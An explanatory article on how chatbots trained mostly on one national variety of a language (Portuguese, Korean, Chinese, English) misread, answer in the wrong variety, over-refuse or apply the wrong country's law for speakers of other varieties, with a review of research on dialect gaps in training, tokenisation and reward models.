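# When a language model aligned on one national variety of a language serves speakers of another

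## Language varieties, political borders and how chatbots are trained

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. The model learns each language from whatever text its makers could collect, and many languages are used in more than one country. Korean is written in both North and South Korea, Portuguese in Portugal, Brazil, Angola and Mozambique, and English in the United States, India, Nigeria and dozens of other countries. One country usually supplies most of the text, and often most of the people who teach the model how to behave. Users in the other countries then get a chatbot that uses that country's variety of their language and reflects some of its assumptions. Sometimes the chatbot uses an unfamiliar word for "bus", and sometimes it bases an answer on the wrong country's law.

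### Varieties and borders

Linguists use the word "variety" for any form of a language that a particular community uses, with its own words, spelling, grammar or script. The word does not imply that one form ranks above another. In everyday speech, "dialect" suggests something less than the proper language, while "standard language" means the variety that schools, dictionaries and government offices have adopted and given prestige. Dialects and standard languages are both varieties. A pluricentric language has more than one national standard. For example, Brazilian and Portuguese newspapers follow different rules, and both are correct. Japanese has a single standard.

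A speech community is a group of people who share a language variety and the conventions for using it. Its boundaries need not match state borders. Brazilians are the largest group of foreigners in Portugal, and they do not switch to European Portuguese when they arrive. People write Traditional Chinese characters in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, and Simplified ones in mainland China and Singapore.

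When a border divides a language, the varieties on each side drift apart, partly by accident and partly by policy. Jeon and Akdemir gathered the Korean pairs below from Korean scholarship while building a language model for the Northern variety (*DPRK-BERT*, 2021). The Chinese pairs come from *Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), and the Portuguese pairs come from two studies by a Lisbon group, *P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) and *ALBA* (Vieira, Calvo and colleagues, 2026).

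| Communities | Meaning | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| North / South Korea | labour | 로동 (rodong) | 노동 (nodong) |
| North / South Korea | doughnut | 가락지빵 (garakjippang, "ring bread") | 도넛 (doneot) |
| North / South Korea | Denmark | 단마르크 (danmareukeu) | 덴마크 (denmakeu) |
| Mainland China / Taiwan | computer mouse | 鼠标 (shubiao) | 滑鼠 (huashu) |
| Mainland China / Taiwan | online shopping | 网上购物 (wangshang gouwu) | 網路購物 (wanglu gouwu) |
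| Mainland China / Taiwan | brand | 商标 (shangbiao) | 商標 (shangbiao) |
| Portugal / Brazil | bus | autocarro | ônibus |
| Portugal / Brazil | driving licence | carta de condução | carteira de motorista |

North and South Korea spell "labour" differently because the South drops or changes an *r* or *n* at the start of many words of Chinese origin, while the North keeps it. *North or South?* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "ideal", which is *risangjeok* in the North and *isangjeok* in the South. The two countries use different words for "doughnut" because the South borrowed the English word and the North built one from Korean parts.

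In Chinese the script differs too, which leads people to overestimate what software can do by converting characters. Conversion works for "brand", which is the same word in both scripts. But it turns the mainland word for a computer mouse into 鼠標, which is written in Traditional characters but is not the usual word in Taiwan. Differences like these were common enough for Riley, Dozat and colleagues (2022) to build a translation test around them in *FRMT*, with professional translations from English into two regional forms each of Portuguese and Mandarin.

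Forms of address also differ. Portuguese has two everyday words for "you", *tu* and *você*, which Portugal and Brazil use differently. *Dongmu* means a revolutionary comrade in North Korea and a friend in South Korea, where people now mostly avoid it because of the Northern meaning. Official terms differ as well. A ministry is a *seong* in Pyongyang and a *bu* in Seoul, and a personal tax number is a NIF in Portugal and a CPF in Brazil.

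A border can also change what people may say in public. In the extreme case, North Korea adopted a law in January 2023 against Southern speech, which it calls the "puppet language" in the text. Outsiders know the text from a copy that Daily NK, a Seoul news site, obtained and translated as *Pyongyang Cultural Language Protection Act* (2023). South Korea's unification ministry told ASIAPRESS (2023), an agency with reporting partners inside the North, that it had obtained the same document.

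Article 19 of the North Korean law forbids young people to call anyone but a relative *oppa* ("elder brother", which Southern women also use for a boyfriend) or to add the Southern honorific *nim* to a job title. Under Article 58, a person who speaks or writes in the Southern manner faces at least six years of reform through labour, and in grave cases a life sentence or death. Article 26 forbids the illegal sale or use of programs that display Southern language, and Article 30 requires people to install a state-approved program that removes it from their phones and computers. On that wording, a chatbot that answers in Seoul's Korean would seem to be banned. South Korea's *Framework Act on Korean Language*, by contrast, lists measures for unifying the languages of the two Koreas, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text.

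Word lists like the one above, especially the Korean ones, deserve some caution. Some Southern linguists and some defectors think that the South's schools and media exaggerate the gap and teach "purified" Northern words that few Northerners use. A popular example gives *jeonjagyesangi*, "electronic calculator", as the North's word for a computer, but the Korean text of the 2023 law uses *kompyuteo*, even though it denounces unapproved foreign words at length.

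### Whose words and judgements enter the model

Developers make a chatbot in stages. They often call the later stages alignment, which means trying to get the model to behave as they intend.

The first stage is pretraining. The program takes a stretch of text, guesses the next word (or piece of a word), and adjusts its internal numbers to make the right guess more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code. The result, called the base model, can continue a recipe or a court ruling in a plausible style, but it does not reliably answer questions. Millions of people wrote the training text without knowing it would be used this way, and the mix of language varieties depends on what was collected. Vieira and colleagues describe the existing Portuguese training data as mainly Brazilian, and Brazil has about twenty times Portugal's population. Hardly any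 digital text exists in the North Korean variety. Jeon and Akdemir trained their model on 27,401 articles from *Rodong Sinmun*, the ruling party's newspaper, so it learned Northern Korean as that paper's editors write it.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on example requests with good answers. The examples amount to far less text than pretraining used, and someone has chosen each one or set the rules for choosing them. Employees and contractors write some of them, and other language models write many of the rest, which can pass an older model's habits on to a new one. Besides the facts in an answer, whoever writes an example decides how long the answer should be, whether to address the user as *tu* or *você*, and which country's emergency number to give when the user has not said where they live. Good examples in the right variety may not be enough to change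 how a model writes. Ferreira and colleagues tested which variety of Portuguese models answer in and found that Gervásio, which its makers had fine-tuned for European Portuguese, still leaned towards Brazilian.

In preference tuning, the model produces several answers to one request and a rater picks the best. The developer usually uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the choices. The choices reflect the judgement of the raters and of whoever wrote their instructions, and increasingly the rater is itself a language model following written guidelines. A rater in São Paulo who finds European Portuguese phrasing stiff could mark it down without any ill will, and the reward model might then give lower scores to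 millions of other answers phrased that way.

Safety training uses much the same techniques for the narrower purpose of teaching the model which requests to turn down and which to answer with care. The company writes a policy, collects or invents requests that test it, and trains the model to give answers that fit. Many companies add a separate filter that scans messages for signs of danger. The policy reflects the judgement of the company's policy staff and lawyers, under the laws that bind them. The test requests also reflect the judgement of the people who invent them, who can include only the slurs, euphemisms and sensitive subjects they know.

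### Four things that can go wrong

An invented example, including the chatbot's answers below, makes the possible failures easier to tell apart. Marta rents a flat in Lisbon. Her landlord wants to raise the rent and threatens to keep her deposit if she moves out before the contract ends. She asks a chatbot whether he can do this, in the Portuguese she would use with anyone: *O senhorio quer aumentar a renda e ficar com a caução se eu sair antes do fim do contrato. Pode fazer isto?*

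The model may misread her. *Renda* is the ordinary word for rent in Portugal, but in Brazil it usually means income, and rent is *aluguel*. A model trained mostly on Brazilian text could think the landlord wants to earn more, and reply with general remarks on property as an investment. The rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear, so a large model should seldom make this mistake, but weaker systems have made worse ones. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Learning How to Translate North Korean through South Korean*, gave public translation programs a North Korean sentence about an arrival in Vladivostok, in the Russian Federation. The program from Naver, a South Korean company, returned "Ulajibos Tok City, a training room for RoC".

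The cause can be the fixed list of word pieces that a language model uses to handle text. Jeon and Akdemir found that 52 syllables in the Northern newspaper were missing from the list of the Southern model they started from. Any word containing one of them, such as the Northern name for Germany, reached the model as a single "unknown".

Even if the model understands Marta perfectly, it may answer in Brazilian Portuguese if that is its default variety, the one it writes in when nobody tells it which to use. Her *senhorio* becomes a *locador*, her *renda* becomes *aluguel*, and the grammar changes too. Marta can follow every word, and the advice may be sound, but she would have to rewrite it before using it in a letter to her landlord. If she were a schoolchild or a civil servant, the Brazilian forms might count as errors.

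The model may also refuse or hedge where it would have helped a Brazilian. Say Marta mentions that she shares the flat with *uma rapariga do Porto*. In Portugal this means a girl or young woman from Porto, but in parts of Brazil *rapariga* is a coarse word for a prostitute, and a filter built on Brazilian examples could misclassify a question about a deposit as one about sex work. The model might then refuse outright, or it might tell her to consult a lawyer without answering her question. In the second case, she would have no way of knowing that a Brazilian tenant with the same problem had got a full reply.

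The last failure is the hardest for her to notice. The model interprets the question correctly and replies at length in faultless European Portuguese, but it assumes that she lives in Brazil. It tells her what the landlord may do under the *Lei do Inquilinato*, Brazil's tenancy statute, which has no force in Lisbon, and suggests that she have her CPF (Brazilian taxpayer number) ready. Here the mistaken assumption concerns law, but on other subjects it could concern customs, such as what to bring to a funeral or how to address a professor, or politics, such as what to call a disputed territory or whether citizens may criticise the government.

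### Why one score is not enough

These failures can occur separately, and a test that combines them into one score will hide which of them occurred. When Lyu and colleagues asked models to name everyday objects in Chinese, they sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and "misaligned", the last meaning that the model named the right object but used the other region's word. Two models with the same share of correct replies could therefore differ in that one misidentifies the objects, while the other identifies them but gives a user in Taipei the word used in Beijing.

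A model's ability to read a variety is especially poor evidence of its other abilities in that variety. It may read the variety perfectly and still answer from another country's norms. The usual exam-style tests cannot detect this because the answers to their questions, such as the boiling point of water, do not depend on the asker's country. Park and colleagues criticise evaluations for often failing to separate the ability to understand a variety, to reason from its speakers' perspective and to know specialised facts about their society. When they tested the three separately on the two Koreas, models did slightly worse on science questions in Northern Korean, and their performance dropped more on questions whose answers depended on life in the North.

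Fixing one failure can make another harder for the user to notice. If Marta tells the chatbot to write in European Portuguese, it may stop using Brazilian words but still rely on the Brazilian statute. She would then lose her best clue that something was wrong.

A user's language variety also doesn't always match the country whose norms apply. If Marta had a Brazilian flatmate who asked the same question about the same contract in Brazilian Portuguese, the best answer would probably keep the Brazilian wording and apply Portuguese law. A tester who combines variety and norms into a single "localisation" score can't sensibly grade that answer.

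## How training comes to favour one variety

The text developers collect already favours some varieties over others, and each later stage of training can widen or narrow the difference. Nearly all the stage-by-stage measurements concern English, so they may not apply to a language like Korean, where one variety has almost no digital text.

### Shares of the training text

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as *color* and *colour* or *apartment* and *flat*, and counted them in six public collections that developers use for pretraining. In C4, a cleaned copy of 365 million web pages, the American form's share of each pair's occurrences averaged 75% for spellings and 67% for vocabulary. Wikipedia was the most balanced, at 73% and 61%, and a collection of unpublished novels was the least, at 87%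 and 75%.

The vocabulary figures are rougher than the spelling figures, because a simple count includes every sense of a word, so *flat* in "flat tyre" is counted along with *flat* meaning an apartment. Nayeem and Rafiei had to drop the pair *mail* and *post* from one later dataset because *post* so often meant a message on a website.

Schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia have long followed British forms. But the count leaves out words and grammar peculiar to Indian or Nigerian English, whose shares are presumably much smaller.

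Portuguese training data are mainly Brazilian, as Vieira and colleagues noted, but there is no percentage to compare with these. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a new collection of 41 billion tokens (the word pieces developers use to measure text) from Portugal's part of the web. It also reports that most multilingual collections treat Portuguese as a single variety. A developer who never labels the two varieties can't balance them and may not notice the imbalance.

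The data for the later stages of training also favour American English. Nayeem and Rafiei counted the same word pairs in 21 public datasets for fine-tuning, preference tuning and safety training. None of the datasets favoured British forms, and American forms made up 76% of the 28.9 million occurrences overall and 81% of those in the preference and safety data.

### Cutting words into pieces

A tokeniser cuts text into pieces, called tokens, from a model's fixed list. Developers build the list with an algorithm that gives frequent strings of letters in a sample of text their own tokens. The tokeniser splits rarer strings into several tokens. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of *building*, which can be a single token, while *buildin'* may take three. The extra tokens take more computation to process and use up more of the text a model can take in at once. The Northern Korean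 syllables that Jeon and Akdemir found missing from a Southern model's list are an extreme case, since that model could not assemble them even from smaller tokens.

The differences within English are modest. The tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o uses an average of 2.65 tokens for the American spellings in Nayeem and Rafiei's list and 2.77 for the British ones. For vocabulary, the averages are 2.21 and 2.57. Developers also reuse each other's tokenisers, so you can't infer much from where a company is based. StableLM 2, a British model, splits every word on the list exactly as OpenAI's GPT-4 does.

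A less common variety doesn't always take more tokens. Yang compared tweets in African American English, the variety that many Black Americans speak, with versions that people rewrote in standard American English. The originals took 0.07 more tokens per word. But Indian and Singaporean English took slightly fewer tokens than the standard versions of the same sentences, perhaps because the software that generated the Indian and Singaporean versions drops some small words.

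Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, asked whether such differences predict how well models do. They used two measures, each of which takes English as the yardstick:

tokenisation parity = tokens in the sentence ÷ tokens in its English translation

information parity = −ln P(English text) ÷ −ln P(same text in the other variety)

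Here P is the probability the model gives to the text. With one widely used tokeniser, German has a tokenisation parity of 1.26, meaning it needs 1.26 times as many tokens as English, and Kannada needs 2.19 times as many. Information parity falls when the model predicts the other text less well than the English.

The two measures mattered for different tasks. Models that had to copy the answer to a question out of a passage tended to score lower on varieties that the tokeniser cut into more pieces. Information parity was the better predictor of scores when models had to name the topic of a text. On a third task, naming the dialect itself, the relation with fragmentation reversed, and the models that did best at the task scored higher on heavily fragmented text. Kanjirangat and colleagues suggest that the fragments preserve spellings and endings that identify a dialect, even if the model captures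 little of their meaning.

These correlations are weak evidence about varieties of the same language, such as the Portuguese of Lisbon and São Paulo. Many of the test languages differ from English in script and in the amount of text available, so the correlations mostly reflect distance from English.

Yang tested the tokeniser's role more directly by making nine models read their input one character at a time. If the way the tokeniser splits text caused the accuracy gap between standard and African American English, the gap should have shrunk. On a set of reasoning problems written in both varieties, it widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. So the way a tokeniser splits a user's question probably explains little of the gap. But the models had learned English through an ordinary tokeniser, and the experiment can't show what effect that had.

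Models also assign lower probability to the rarer forms when the number of tokens is the same. Nayeem and Rafiei compared sentences such as "The word is colour" and "The word is color", keeping only pairs of equal token length. All ten models they tested predicted the British version less well. The ten were five base models and their finished versions, and the difference was larger in each finished version than in its base model. In StableLM 2 it nearly doubled, from 0.21 to 0.40 (in natural-log units per token). The later stages of training may teach a preference for American forms, or they may raise the probability of whatever was already more likely, which would widen the gap without any new preference.

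A result on African American English suggests why training on text in one variety may do little to improve a model's handling of another. Yang calculated how nine base models would adjust their internal numbers after reading the same problem in standard English and in African American English. The average similarity between the two adjustments was 0.35, where 1 means identical. Two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57, and deleting 15% of the characters from a standard problem had about the same effect as changing the variety (0.36). Yang trained no models, so this is only indirect evidence about learning. It is consistent with *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), in which six models still assigned a higher probability to a standard continuation after a passage in African American English.

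### Measuring the stages separately

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, made the first stage-by-stage measurement of how alignment affects speakers of different Englishes. They tested nine models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Two were base models, Mistral and Meta's Llama 2. Three had been through supervised fine-tuning, and four were finished chatbots that had also been through preference tuning. Meta never released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects of its two tuning stages.

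The test used transcripts of pairs of speakers from the United States, India and Nigeria playing a game like Taboo in English. One player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. Ryan and colleagues kept the games that ended in a correct guess, cut each transcript off just before that guess, and asked the model for the secret word. The model scored if it gave that word and none of the forbidden ones.

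The base Llama 2 model got about 5% right and the base Mistral model about 8%, with a gap of roughly one percentage point between the varieties. After alignment, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, as the gains for two models built on Mistral show.

| Supervised fine-tuning step | US English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
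| Mistral to Mistral SFT | +29.3 points | +20.3 points | +15.2 points |
| Mistral to OpenChat | +36.3 points | +27.9 points | +20.3 points |

So every group gained, and Americans gained most. Preference tuning then changed much less. Tuning Mistral SFT into the chatbot Zephyr brought a further significant gain for US English, but tuning OpenChat into the chatbot Starling produced no significant changes.

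I̶t is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning created the gap, but the base models' scores are too low to support that.

A model that gets only one game in fifteen right mostly fails because it does not treat the task as guessing a word, so its scores would barely show any difference in how well it understands American and Nigerian speech. The gap may already have existed after pretraining, and fine-tuning may have made it visible. Players in the two countries also had different conversations, so some of the difference may come from their clues rather than their English.

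American English does not always gain the most. An appendix reports that Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI that went through fine-tuning only, gained 7.4 points on Indian English and 4.0 on US English, but still gained the least on Nigerian English, at 2.4.

The same kind of training often helped speakers of other languages, even though the developers set out to make English chatbots. On a reading test in nine languages, most scores rose and none fell significantly. The fine-tuning data for one of the models, Tülu 2, turned out to be 13% non-English, and Ryan and colleagues traced part of the improvement to this. Performance in Bengali, which had only 71 examples, got worse on a second test. A modest amount of text in a language seems to help a lot during fine-tuning, but the researchers did not test whether a similar amount of Nigerian English would help Nigerians.

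Alignment also moved the models' opinions towards American ones. Ryan and colleagues took 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, and compared the probability each model gave each answer with the share of respondents who chose it. Llama 2 started out 2.5 points closer to Nigerian respondents than to American ones, and Llama 2 Chat ended up 3.5 points closer to the Americans. The gap in favour of Americans grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordanians, and from 1.4 to 3.1 relative to Chinese respondents. All the models went from being closer to Nigerians to being closer to Americans, but their agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, hardly changed. The shifts are small, and they concern a model's opinions, which can change independently of its spelling or grammar.

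Ryan and colleagues gave the published reward model behind Starling 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score the same answer with each of 181 countries filled in. On average, it ranked the United States above every other country except Morocco. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, the model's ranking closely matched the respondents', with a correlation of 0.93. But the full list has some odd placements, with Botswana and Senegal ahead of the United Kingdom, and Germany below Jordan.

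But this bias did not reach the chatbot. When Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries by the probability Starling itself assigned to each answer, the ranking resembled the Mistral base model's and had little in common with the reward model's. Their explanation is that preference tuning included hardly any questions of this sort, so the reward model's bias could not influence the chatbot's answers to them. A bias in a reward model is therefore not enough to show that the chatbot trained with it has the same bias.

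All of these models are old, and no re-run of the word-guessing test on newer ones has turned up. In the closest later work, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), Kou, Li and colleagues followed ten series of openly released models through each stage of training. They measured the style of the replies, not their accuracy. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and in six other varieties, and calculated how much of the difference between the requests carried over into the replies, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

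In one of the series, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, the figure for British spelling fell from 0.17 in the base model to 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.06 after preference tuning, so the two stages lowered it by about the same amount. The figure for African American English was only 0.02 in the base model, and fine-tuning reduced it almost to zero. Preference tuning may matter more for how a model writes than for whose speech it understands.

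Kou and colleagues also looked at what preference tuning had made more probable, even where the model's replies didn't show it. They compared pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English. After allowing for how probable each reply was before tuning, they found that tuning favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American or Singaporean English in all ten series. This could equally reflect a preference for prestigious varieties or a difference between kinds of feature, because the British features were spellings and the African American ones were mostly grammar.

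### What reward models prefer

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American English, which they call African American Language. They started from a standard test in which each request comes with a better and a worse reply, and a reward model is right if it scores the better one higher. Removing the programming questions left 1,843 items. They then used software to rewrite the requests and replies, first with ten grammar rules and then with respellings that reflect pronunciation.

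All 17 models did worse on the rewritten items. The drop averaged four percentage points, with a maximum of seven, and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. For example, one model correctly preferred a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but when it was reworded as "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model preferred the reply that gave the PIN as 1234.

Mire and colleagues next compared the scores for the same reply in both varieties. All 17 reward models scored mainstream English higher, even when the request was in African American English. A chatbot trained to maximise these scores would learn to answer African American users in mainstream English, whichever variety they wrote in.

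That finding depends heavily on the software's output being decent African American English. Speakers had rated the respelling program's text about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so it may have scored lower with the reward models because it was awkward. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 texts written by people, mostly tweets, along with mainstream versions. Six models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the original and two had no clear preference. The tweets aren't an ideal test either, because reward models are built to score replies and the tweets weren't replies to anything. A fair test would need replies written by speakers of both varieties. Until then, the general preference for mainstream English remains unproven.

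Yang's results in *The Dialect Tax* suggest a less consistent bias. Ten reward models scored the same answer to a problem written in either standard or African American English. Scores were slightly higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems. However, the experiment varied the wording of the question, whereas preference tuning compares different answers to the same question, so the results provide little evidence about which variety a chatbot would learn to write.

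### How a small preference can grow

The mathematics of preference tuning shows how standard forms could come to dominate a chatbot's writing even if raters prefer them only slightly. The inputs here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring reply *a* to reply *b* depends on the difference between their rewards, r(a) and r(b):

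P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Take two replies with the same content, one in the standard variety and one in a rarer variety, and let raters choose the standard one 60% of the time. Solving for the difference in reward gives

r(standard) − r(rarer) = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

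The developer then trains the chatbot to earn a high average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. A number called β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. Write π(y) for the probability that the chatbot gives reply *y* to some request, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. The quantity to maximise is

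the sum over all replies of π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))]

The probabilities have to add up to 1. Under that condition, setting the derivative for each reply to zero shows that r(y) − β ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging gives the optimum:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y) ÷ β)

Any part of the reward that depends only on the request is the same for every reply to that request, so it cancels out when the replies are compared. This is why Yang's experiment with reworded questions can't settle the matter.

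If the reference model writes 70% of its replies in the standard variety and 30% in the rarer one, and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the standard variety start at 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33. Training multiplies them by e^(0.405 ÷ 0.1), or about 57.7, which is the raters' mild preference of 1.5 to 1 raised to the tenth power. The new odds are about 135 to 1, so the standard variety's share of replies rises from 70% to roughly 99.3%.

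| Raters choosing the standard form | Reward gap | Standard share after training, β = 1 | Standard share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 70.8% | 77.7% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 74.0% | 94.6% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 77.8% | 99.3% |

The result depends on β as much as on the raters. If 60% of raters instead preferred the rarer variety, the same training with β at 0.1 would turn the 70:30 mix into about 4:96. A modest change in who does the rating could therefore, in principle, reverse a chatbot's default variety.

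The same arithmetic applies to direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the reward model, because, as Kou and colleagues explain, it uses the logarithm of π(y) ÷ π_ref(y) as an implicit reward.

In practice the effect should be much weaker. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and developers usually stop well before it. The reward model also has to learn the preference from its training data, and a pair of replies that are both in standard English contains no information about which variety is preferred. Kou and colleagues detected dialect features in fewer than 1% of the requests in the preference data for OLMo 2 and for Tülu 3, a later version of Tülu 2.

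They also tried to train a small model to favour dialect. They added pairs in which the preferred reply was in African American or Singaporean English and the rejected one was the same reply in standard English, as if raters chose the dialect every time. They then checked whether the model had begun to match its users on dialect features absent from the added pairs. It had not with 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 extra pairs. With 60,000, a third of all the data, it did in all four training runs, but by very different amounts. *DiaLLM* (2026), which tried to adapt models to several Englishes, likewise found that preference tuning made mostly small and inconsistent changes on top of supervised fine-tuning.

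The order of the training stages also limits the effect. In preference tuning, raters can only choose among the replies they are given, which developers often generate with the model itself. If fine-tuning has already removed nearly all African American English from those replies, raters who would have preferred it will rarely see it.

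## Accuracy when the question is written in another variety

A chatbot that always writes standard American English might still answer questions written in other varieties just as accurately. Researchers check this by asking a model the same questions in two varieties and marking both sets of answers against the same key. The difference between the two scores is the dialect gap.

### Measuring the gap

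How large a gap looks depends on how one expresses it. When Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) put yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o for their benchmark *EnDive*, the model got 91.75% right in standard American English and 88.33% right in African American English. That is a gap of 3.4 percentage points. Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024), in *DIALECTBENCH*, prefer a relative figure:

relative gap = (score in the standard variety − score in the other variety) ÷ score in the standard variety

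By this formula, GPT-4o's gap is 3.7%. But its error rate rises from 8.25% to 11.67%, so a person writing in African American English would get 41% more wrong answers.

The test needs every question in both varieties. Speakers can rewrite the questions, as they did for ReDial, the set of about 1,200 reasoning problems that Yang used. This is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a program called Multi-VALUE, which applies grammatical rules from eWAVE, a database in which linguists rated how common 235 grammatical features are in 77 varieties of English. For example, Multi-VALUE can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". Other researchers ask a language model to rewrite the questions. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, which is a little awkward because they also tested GPT-4o on the rewritten questions.

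### Six Englishes on three benchmarks

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran Multi-VALUE on three question sets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ contains science exam questions, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from accounting to religion. They changed only the questions and left the answer options and supporting passages in standard English. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini.

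The table covers only the questions that each model had answered correctly in standard American English. It shows the share that each model still got right after the rewrite, from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

| Variety | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 93.9–96.7% | 99.2–99.6% | 89.3–95.2% |
| Appalachian English | 92.0–94.8% | 98.1–99.2% | 86.8–93.8% |
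| Southern US English | 90.1–94.8% | 98.4–99.1% | 83.1–92.6% |
| African American English | 85.9–95.0% | 98.2–99.1% | 84.4–92.3% |
| Indian English | 86.9–93.6% | 97.5–98.5% | 81.3–91.2% |
| Singaporean English | 83.3–92.3% | 96.4–98.0% | 78.4–89.9% |

These figures make the gap look bigger than it is. Pan and colleagues kept only the questions a model got right in standard English, which set that score at 100%, so the dialect score could only be the same or lower. This leaves out questions that the model got wrong in standard English but right in dialect. The overall scores include those questions, and are quite different for African American English on MMLU.

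| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Change | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.1% | 34.2% | +0.1 points | 84.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 59.5% | −1.8 points | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.5% | 69.2% | −2.3 points | 92.3% |

Gemma lost almost a sixth of its right answers but scored no worse, because it gained about as many new ones. Luck probably explains most of these changes, since almost any change of wording could turn a lucky guess into an unlucky one. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 34%, and about two-thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses.

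The overall scores also don't all cover the same questions. GPT-4o mini seems to lose 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English, but its score for that variety covers only the 6,772 questions that the software changed, while its standard score covers 11,672. Since the model kept 95.2% of its right answers, the rewriting can account for at most about 3.3 points of the drop. The rest must come from comparing different sets of questions. For African American English the two sets overlap almost completely, so the comparison is safer.

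### Would any rewording do the same?

The natural check is to reword the questions in ordinary standard English and count how many the models still answer correctly. Pan and colleagues' main results do not include this control. Some changes may be harmless, since removing "the" rarely lowered accuracy, but moving a phrase such as "in the park" to the front of the sentence lowered it in all three models.

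In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) came closest to running the missing control. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek reword questions from eight MMLU subjects, both freely and in five specified ways, one of which was African American English. Free rewording lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 56.7% to 54.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 46.6% to 44.8%. These drops are about as large as those that African American English caused for Mistral and GPT-4o mini in Pan and colleagues' test.

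Chataigner and colleagues tested nine models on African American English versions of MMLU questions and found no significant change in accuracy for any of them. This is weak evidence against a dialect gap, because six of the models scored below 28%, barely above chance, and had little accuracy to lose. Questions also stayed in standard English if the automatic filter rejected all their dialect versions, which would have diluted any effect.

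Yang found a clearer effect using the ReDial problems, which people rewrote by hand. Models scored 3.09 points lower on average on the African American English versions. Yang also randomly changed characters in the standard versions or translated them into other languages, which lowered scores by 0.04 to 1.23 points. One of these changes deleted 15% of the characters, so models apparently handle badly mistyped questions better than questions in African American English.

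Typing errors don't change sentence structure, so they don't properly control for paraphrasing. ReDial's standard versions also come from published benchmarks, which the models may have seen during training. Any human rewriting, in dialect or not, could remove that advantage. A better experiment would have a second group of people rewrite the same problems in standard English.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* controlled for rewording, but on a task without right answers. It asked six models whether social media posts were positive or negative. It then compared each post with a second African American English version, made by back-translation, and kept the posts that received the same label both times. If rewording alone explained why the standard English versions often got different labels, most of the disagreement should have disappeared among these stable posts, but between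 82% and 95% of it remained. For DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B, more than a third of the stable posts still changed label in standard English.

The gap for African American English is probably real, and on reasoning problems it is around three points for fairly small models. It is still unclear how much of the loss on MMLU is due to dialect.

### What grammatical rules leave out

Researchers who use rules to convert questions into a dialect can apply one rule at a time. Pan and colleagues found three rules that each, on the questions where it applied, accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost under the full set of dialect rules. These rules use *it* for *there* ("It's a lake in the park"), leave out *is* or *are* before a noun ("She a teacher"), and replace *you* with *y'all*.

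Some of that damage may come from applying the rules clumsily. Southerners mostly say *y'all* to more than one person, but the *you* in "Can you freeze milk?" means anybody. Software that replaces every *you* would produce "Can y'all freeze milk?", which is a slightly different question.

In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) had linguists who speak the varieties re-rate the features in the eWAVE database. The new ratings of how common a feature is among users matched the old ones only 34% of the time. eWAVE also covers only grammar, so it leaves out spellings such as *colour* and vocabulary such as *flat*. When an earlier system based on eWAVE rewrote a question about a linen closet in Irish English, it added *thou*, which Irish annotators called archaic, and kept "linen closet", which is called a "hot press" in Ireland.

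These faults could bias a measured gap in either direction. Multi-VALUE, designed as a stress test, gives rare features extra weight, and eWAVE describes spontaneous speech, which is often less formal than writing. Both would make the gap too large, while leaving out local words and spellings would make it too small.

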